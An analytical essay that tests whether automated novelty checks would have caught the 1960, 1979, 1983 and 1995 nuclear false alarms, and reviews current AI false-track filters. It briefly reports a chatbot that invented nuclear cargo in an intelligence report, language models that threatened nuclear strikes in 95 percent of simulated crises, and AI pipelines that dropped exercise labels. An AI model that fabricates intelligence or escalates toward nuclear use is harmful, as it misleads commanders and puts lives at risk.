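The engineers may use only data that existed before the alarm, and only measurements they would have wanted anyway for recognising missiles. They must also specify which data stream the novelty check receives, because a program that reads radar tracks cannot use satellite detections. The check must return a result within three minutes of the first report, roughly the time officers have to judge a warning. If it raises a flag, the officer on duty looks for confirmation while the alarm stays in force. The comparison ignores the limits of 1960 computers, which would have ruled out most modern methods.

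The engineers must then decide what to treat as familiar. None of the warning systems had ever recorded an attack, so examples of missiles had to come from test launches and simulations. Recordings of ordinary sky, sea and cloud were much easier to get. A missile-based check treats the tracks of tested or simulated missiles as familiar and flags any object that does not look like one of them. A background-based check treats everyday readings as familiar and flags anything unusual, which could well be a missile. The verdicts below assume a missile-based check unless otherwise stated.

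### 1960: an object that barely moved

For 1960, the obvious data for a novelty check is the list of tracks from Thule's radars. Ray includes course and speed among the measurements these radars supplied. The computer already used the time an object took to cross between the two radar fans, so engineers could have calculated the usual crossing time from simulated missile paths and given it to the check without thinking of the moon.

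Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulated missiles took 60 seconds on average to get from one fan to the other, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The moon took 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, so its score would have been

(1,200 − 60) / 20 = 57 standard deviations

Any sensible threshold would flag that score, but the check could calculate it only after the second crossing, 17 minutes past the deadline. A rule that flags the lack of a second crossing within two minutes would give a result much sooner. Two minutes is three standard deviations above the average, so if the crossing times follow a normal curve, only about one missile in 740 takes longer.

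| Object | Time between the fans | Standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Average missile (invented) | 60 seconds | 0 |
| Anything that has not reached the upper fan after two minutes | More than 120 seconds | More than 3 |
| The moon, by Ray's figure | 1,200 seconds | 57 |
| A satellite 500 kilometres up, flying straight towards the radar | About 43 seconds | 0.85 |

The satellite's crossing time, which follows from the geometry of its orbit, is closer to the missile average than the crossing times of about two in five missiles. A check on crossing times would therefore have missed the satellites that raised false alarms at Thule and Clear in 1961, though it would have caught the moon in October 1960. It would also have caught the electrical interference that occurred between those events, because the interference produced reports in only one fan.

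The quickest clue was how long the object stayed in the lower fan. If the fan is one degree thick, a missile 3,000 kilometres away climbs out of it in about 20 seconds, while the moon takes more than a quarter of an hour. A check on this time could have flagged the object within a minute, but engineers might not have thought to include one, since the impact prediction did not require it.

The radars had been standing at Thule since August, so engineers might have recorded a moonrise during tests. If they had left it in the training data, the check would have treated the moon as familiar. The two-minute rule can also be wrong about a real missile. Ray records that engineers tilted part of one radar's coverage at Clear down to catch missiles launched at low angles, which would otherwise have escaped both sites. A missile on a slightly higher path might cross the lower fan and never reach the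 upper one, and the rule would then count against a real attack.

The check would probably have flagged the moon. But it would have helped NORAD little, because NORAD could see at about the same time that there was no impact prediction, which also suggested a false alarm.

### 1979: an attack made to look real

An input-level novelty check on the attack reports reaching NORAD's displays would not have flagged the simulated attack of 1979. There had never been a real mass missile attack, so the check's designers would have had to train it on simulations, quite possibly from the same software, and the 1979 data would have closely resembled the training data.

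Simulated data can lack the static and gaps found in live readings, and a check trained on live readings might detect that. But the check would need data close to the raw readings, because most of the noise is gone by the time a display shows an attack as a number of missiles with launch and impact points.

Comparing the reports with the live sensors would have exposed the false alarm. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the satellites had detected none. Even a satellite that missed one launch in ten would practically never miss 200 in a row if the misses were independent, so the only serious alternative to a false alarm is that the satellite or its data link has failed. A program can check for that by confirming that the satellite is still sending its usual background detections. The officers at SAC and the Pentagon made much the same checks within 60 seconds,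 and a computer with the same data could have matched them.

A provenance check would probably have worked too, unless the simulated data entered before the point where live messages receive their code. Nobody can be sure, because NORAD never reproduced the fault. The test data of 6 March 1980 might well have passed such a check, since they came from a sensor's own ground station.

Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* applies the lesson of 1979 to armed forces that now use AI to write and analyse war games. In its imagined example, one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes a response. The exercise label is lost along the way, and an officer receives three reports that agree because they all come from one invented event. The article recommends labels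 that stay with the data, exercise permissions that expire, and trials in which testers deliberately introduce faults. The trials are the most useful of these, because the failures of 1979 and 1980 occurred at handovers that people had assumed were safe.

Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* relays a CNN report of a similar case. An American intelligence analyst in Hawaii reportedly asked a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components, and the analyst used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Commanders trusted the format and authorised an interception, which others stopped at the last minute. The account is second-hand and does not concern missile warning, but a novelty check would have been as little use as in 1979, because the finished report looked exactly like a real one.

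### 1983: which measurements the check receives

Whether a machine novelty check would have caught the 1983 false alarm depends on the data. This is true even if sunlight on high clouds caused the alarm, as outside analysts believe.

| What the check receives | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness alone | No flag | The reflections were already bright enough for the software to report launches |
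| Sun angle, with no equinox in the data | Flag | The check has no record of this lighting |
| Sun angle, with an equinox in the data | Probably no flag | The lighting looks ordinary |
| Sun angle and cloud together | Possibly a flag | Each is common, but the combination is rare |
| Position over several sweeps | Probably a flag | A cloud does not climb |

The two rows on sun angle depend on what had happened six months earlier. September 1983 was Oko's first autumn on duty, but the system had already operated through the March equinox, and in mid-March the sun stands as high over Montana as it does in late September. If a satellite had watched Malmstrom on those March afternoons without incident, a check trained on the records would have classed the same light in September as harmless. March may have lacked the clouds needed to cause a false alarm.

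A check that scores sun angle and cloud together could have caught such a combination, but it needs far more data because it has to learn which pairs are normal. Nine months of service would have given it data from only one equinox, with whatever clouds were over Montana that month. A flag based on lighting also could not have shown whether missiles were in the air, since a real launch that afternoon would have received the same flag. Petrov would have learned from it that nobody had tested the software in such conditions. That was true and useful, and it contradicts the highest reliability rating that his console reportedly displayed.

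Movement is better evidence, because a missile climbing at two kilometres a second rises 20 kilometres between ten-second sweeps. A check that compared several sweeps would probably have raised a flag well within the deadline, unless the software had linked clouds that lit up one after another into a single track. The visual check by Petrov's crew was equivalent, so here too the program would have automated something people were already doing.

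Petrov argued that five missiles were too few for a real attack. A novelty check trained only on simulated mass attacks would have flagged any small number. But Podvig notes that the Soviet system distinguished between a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch, so its designers had provided for an attack of five. A check trained on all three categories would have classified the number as familiar.

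### 1995: a real rocket

In January 1995 the Olenegorsk radar tracked a real object that climbed and shed its stages at about the same heights and speeds as a Trident. A check trained on Trident flights would have detected little unusual in the first part of the track, and no provenance check would have rejected live data from a working radar.

The resemblance ended after about a minute and a half, when a Trident would have fired another stage. A check that scored the whole sequence could have raised a flag within the three minutes if the engineers had good data on all three stages. But the flag would have meant only that the object was not behaving like a normal Trident. It could still have been another kind of missile or a faulty Trident.

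Once the rocket was coasting, its predicted impact point was more informative than any comparison with earlier flights, and the Russian officers seem to have used that point.

If the engineers had trained a background-based check on radar records of the smaller research rockets previously launched from Andøya, it would have flagged the Black Brant as unlike those harmless rockets. The same rocket could therefore count as familiar in one design and as highly unusual in the other, and either result would have made the officers less likely to dismiss it.

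The missing information was Norway's launch notice. A program could easily have compared the track with the dates and sea areas in the notice. But the notice probably never reached the radar crew, and it would not have reached their computer either.

### The verdicts beside the human signs

| Year | Sign the officers relied on | Input-level check | What would have settled it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
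| 1960 | No impact prediction | Probably flags the moon within one or two minutes | The missing impact prediction | No moonrise in the training data |
| 1979 | Live sensors detected no launches | Passes the attack | Comparison with the sensors, and probably a provenance check | The satellites and their links are working |
| 1983 | Five missiles were too few, and the system was new and faulty | Passes the reflections on brightness, probably flags them on movement | A second viewing angle or radar | Sunlight on clouds was the cause |
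| 1995 | The track led to the Arctic Ocean | Passes the rocket at first | Later tracking, or the launch notice | The early track matched a Trident's |

In 1960, 1979 and 1995, the evidence that mattered came from a comparison that a simple program could make without machine learning. In 1983, neither a second viewing angle nor radar could have provided such a comparison in time.

### Would a real attack have raised the same flag?

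Catching a false alarm is little evidence that a novelty check works if the check would also have flagged a real attack. A program that flags every report of an attack would catch all four false alarms, and so would an officer who always answers "false alarm".

This is a practical problem because current radar research uses *out-of-distribution detection* to find targets. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) uses variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress each reading into a few numbers and then rebuild it approximately. The networks are trained only on recordings without targets, and the detector flags any reading that does not fit the background as a possible target.

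A related paper, *Latent-space metrics for Complex-Valued VAE out-of-distribution detection under radar clutter* (2025), applies the Mahalanobis distance to the compressed numbers. It sets the threshold so that the detector flags one background reading in a hundred, and tests the method on simulated echoes and on South African recordings of sea clutter and ships. A flag means that a ship may be present. If an early-warning agency trained a check in the same way, a flag would be evidence of an attack.

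NORAD's test messages are an even simpler example. A check trained on their constant zeros would have immediately flagged both the stray twos of June 1980 and a true report of two missiles, since either would have been equally new.

What matters is how much more often the check flags false alarms than attacks. In terms of odds,

odds of an attack after a flag = odds before × P(flag if attack) / P(flag if false alarm)

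The percentages in the next table are invented. The two right-hand columns show how likely an attack is after a flag, first for an officer who had put the chance at 1 percent on a calm day, then for one who had put it at 50 percent in a severe crisis.

| Check | Attacks flagged | False alarms flagged | Calm day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background-based | 95% | 95% | 1% | 50% |
| Missile-based | 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 10% |

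The background-based check flags almost every false alarm but gives the officer no useful information. The missile-based check is informative, but in a crisis it still leaves a one-in-ten chance of an attack, which no officer could ignore.

Nobody can measure how often a novelty check would flag a nuclear attack, but the evidence on single missiles is much better than it was during the Cold War. In a US Space Force article, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Sodders (2023) writes that the force's personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false ones for every real one, or about five real events a month. Engineers can use these real events to test whether a check recognises ordinary launches.

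This answers part of the objection, because a check that has accepted hundreds of real launches as familiar does not flag everything. But test launches and small wars differ from a nuclear attack, which might involve hundreds of missiles at once, along with decoys, jamming and damaged sensors. A new type of missile could also look unfamiliar. And if a flag made officers less willing to believe a warning, an enemy who knew about the check would have a reason to trigger it.

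### The cost of asking for confirmation

Supporters of novelty checks can reply that the flag only prompts a request for confirmation, whereas a veto could cancel a real warning. A mistaken flag delays the response only by the time it takes to confirm. Long-range missiles leave nearly half an hour, so a one-minute telephone call to the satellite's ground station would use little of it. In an attack from a submarine close to the coast, the same call could use up a good part of the time available.

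Participants at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) similarly worried more about AI output that supports a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about output that people can check without time pressure. A flag is the less worrying kind only when a second sensor can still confirm the report.

Officers may also come to treat a flag differently with use. The project Sodders describes is a machine-learning filter that identifies false missile tracks by comparing dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports that it works on data from the geostationary satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, the successor to the Defense Support Program. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter reduced the false ones by 80 percent without discarding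 a real event.

That result is encouraging, but the tracks contained only about 83 real events if these occurred in the usual proportion. With no errors in 83 cases, the filter could still discard up to 3.5 percent of real missiles, at 95 percent confidence. The developers may have added more real events to the test, which would lower that limit.

Descriptions of the filter differ on whether it hides doubtful tracks or only flags them. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events presented to operators, which suggests that it hides them. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which is developing the filter, told C4ISRNET that the system would mark a track that did not look like a real missile but still show it to the operator. He added that the developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared.

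Stengel's version is safer in principle, but after a few months its flag could work like a veto even though it was still officially advice. If the filter marked 80 percent of the false tracks, operators would receive about 5,200 marked tracks a month, or one every eight or nine minutes. In the study every mark was correct, and an operator who has seen thousands of correct marks has no practical reason to investigate the next one.

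The solution may be to use the check later. Officers cannot investigate 170 marked tracks a day, but the American command posts held only 147 conferences on possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980. A flag that appeared only in such conferences would reach people already looking for evidence and be rare enough for them to take seriously.

The reply also leaves out the cases in which the check raises no flag. In 1979 an input-level check would have found nothing unusual while the display showed a massive attack. An officer who trusted the check might have taken the lack of a flag as evidence that the attack was real, and spent less time comparing the display with the sensors. The same could have happened with the Black Brant rocket in 1995. A check that merely prompts officers to seek confirmation is therefore harmless only if they understand that the absence of a flag gives no information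 about several kinds of false alarm.

The filter for false tracks has the same limit. It could have helped with sunlight on clouds, the kind of error it was built for. It would not have helped with the radar tracks of 1960 and 1995, or with the simulated data of 1979, which entered NORAD's computers downstream of the satellites. It is also trained on false tracks that people have already labelled, so the fifth it fails to remove may well include the least familiar ones.

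### Has anyone replayed the incidents?

Machine learning has entered missile warning with little discussion of the four false alarms. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists workshop heard that AI is already in use in parts of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The Space Force planned to start using the false-track filter in 2025 but does not appear to have announced doing so. On 23 September 2025 it accepted FORGE, a new system for processing satellite warning data, according to Space Operations Command. The contractor SciTec claims that FORGE uses "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system much more sensitive.

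Stengel pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so the better a system becomes at detecting faint missiles, the more it needs a way to dismiss other things. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) likewise says that AI in early warning could give leaders more time but could also report an attack when there is none, and it uses 1983 as its example.

In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that adding AI to nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to other Pentagon uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Erin Dumbacher argued in Foreign Affairs that people should keep control of early warning until engineers have stopped language models from inventing facts, according to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*. Her argument is strong against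 a chatbot that writes warning reports but weaker against a check on crossing times, which returns a number that an officer can compare with the radar data.

The published experiments of 2026 tested different skills. A team at King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play out simulated nuclear crises. The university's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the scenarios. This is worrying evidence about how they bargain, but it is little evidence of how they would judge a doubtful satellite report, because a player in a war game does not have to work out whether the attack is real.

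Work from the European Leadership Network (2026), a security think tank, came closer to what a warning officer does. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, Pogrebna and Paul describe a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The participants included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Such a simulation can show how people use a machine's advice, but it does not test whether a machine can recognise a false sensor reading.

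No one seems to have published a test of a novelty check on the original data from any of the four incidents, and the data may not survive. Describing the incidents to a language model would be easy but misleading, because its training data almost certainly includes accounts of Petrov and the rising moon, so it could answer correctly from memory. A fair test would have to change the country, the sensor, the numbers and the cause, and mix the false alarms with realistic attacks so that a model couldn't get every answer right by rejecting everything.
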